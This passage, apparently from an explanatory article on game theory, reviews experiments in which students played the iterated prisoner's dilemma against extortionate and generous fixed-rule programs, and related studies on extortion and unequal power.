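|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extorter | 69% | 0% | 54% | 0% | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extorter | 86% | 0% | 79% | 0% | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 100% | 8% | 100% | 15% | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 100% | 18% | 100% | 36% | 23.7 cents |

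A student would have earned the most against any of these programs by always cooperating, and the extorters would then have earned more than the generous programs. The extorters earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs, because students cooperated with extorters in only 34 percent of rounds, compared with 68 percent with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

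Against the strong extorter, a student who cooperated in 10 percent fewer rounds earned 1.1 cents less per round, and the extorter earned 2.9 cents less. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the generous programs were just as complex, offered similar incentives and still won much more cooperation. But it was also harder to start cooperating with the extorters, which defected in the first round and, like Press and Dyson's, did not cooperate until the other player had. A student who copied the program's last move would soon have been stuck in mutual defection with the strong extorter, but would have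 cooperated throughout with either generous program. The students' play was fairly close to this, as they cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent after it had defected.

The experiment therefore shows that people resist this kind of extortion, but it doesn't show that they resist because they recognise it. A simple habit of reciprocating could produce much of the same resistance. We also can't tell from this experiment whether people resist extortion better than a model-free program would. Press and Dyson's simulated targets gave in, but a Q-learner with only 60 rounds of experience might not have.

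The students' refusals could not change the programs' behaviour, because the programs followed fixed rules. People who extort can back down, but they don't always. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extorters did not become more cooperative even though their partners defected. They earned less than generous players did in a group without a bonus, and came out ahead only when the experimenters added a €10 bonus for competitive success.

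Whether people give in also depends on the game. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people could extort others successfully only when extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

Unequal power can also make extortion work. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* includes a treatment in which one player had more power and could have a partner replaced. Of the 29 players in this position, 13 became extorters. They earned 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 cents for the others. The extorters' partners earned only 16.1 cents but still cooperated in 59 percent of rounds, perhaps because they risked being replaced if they refused.
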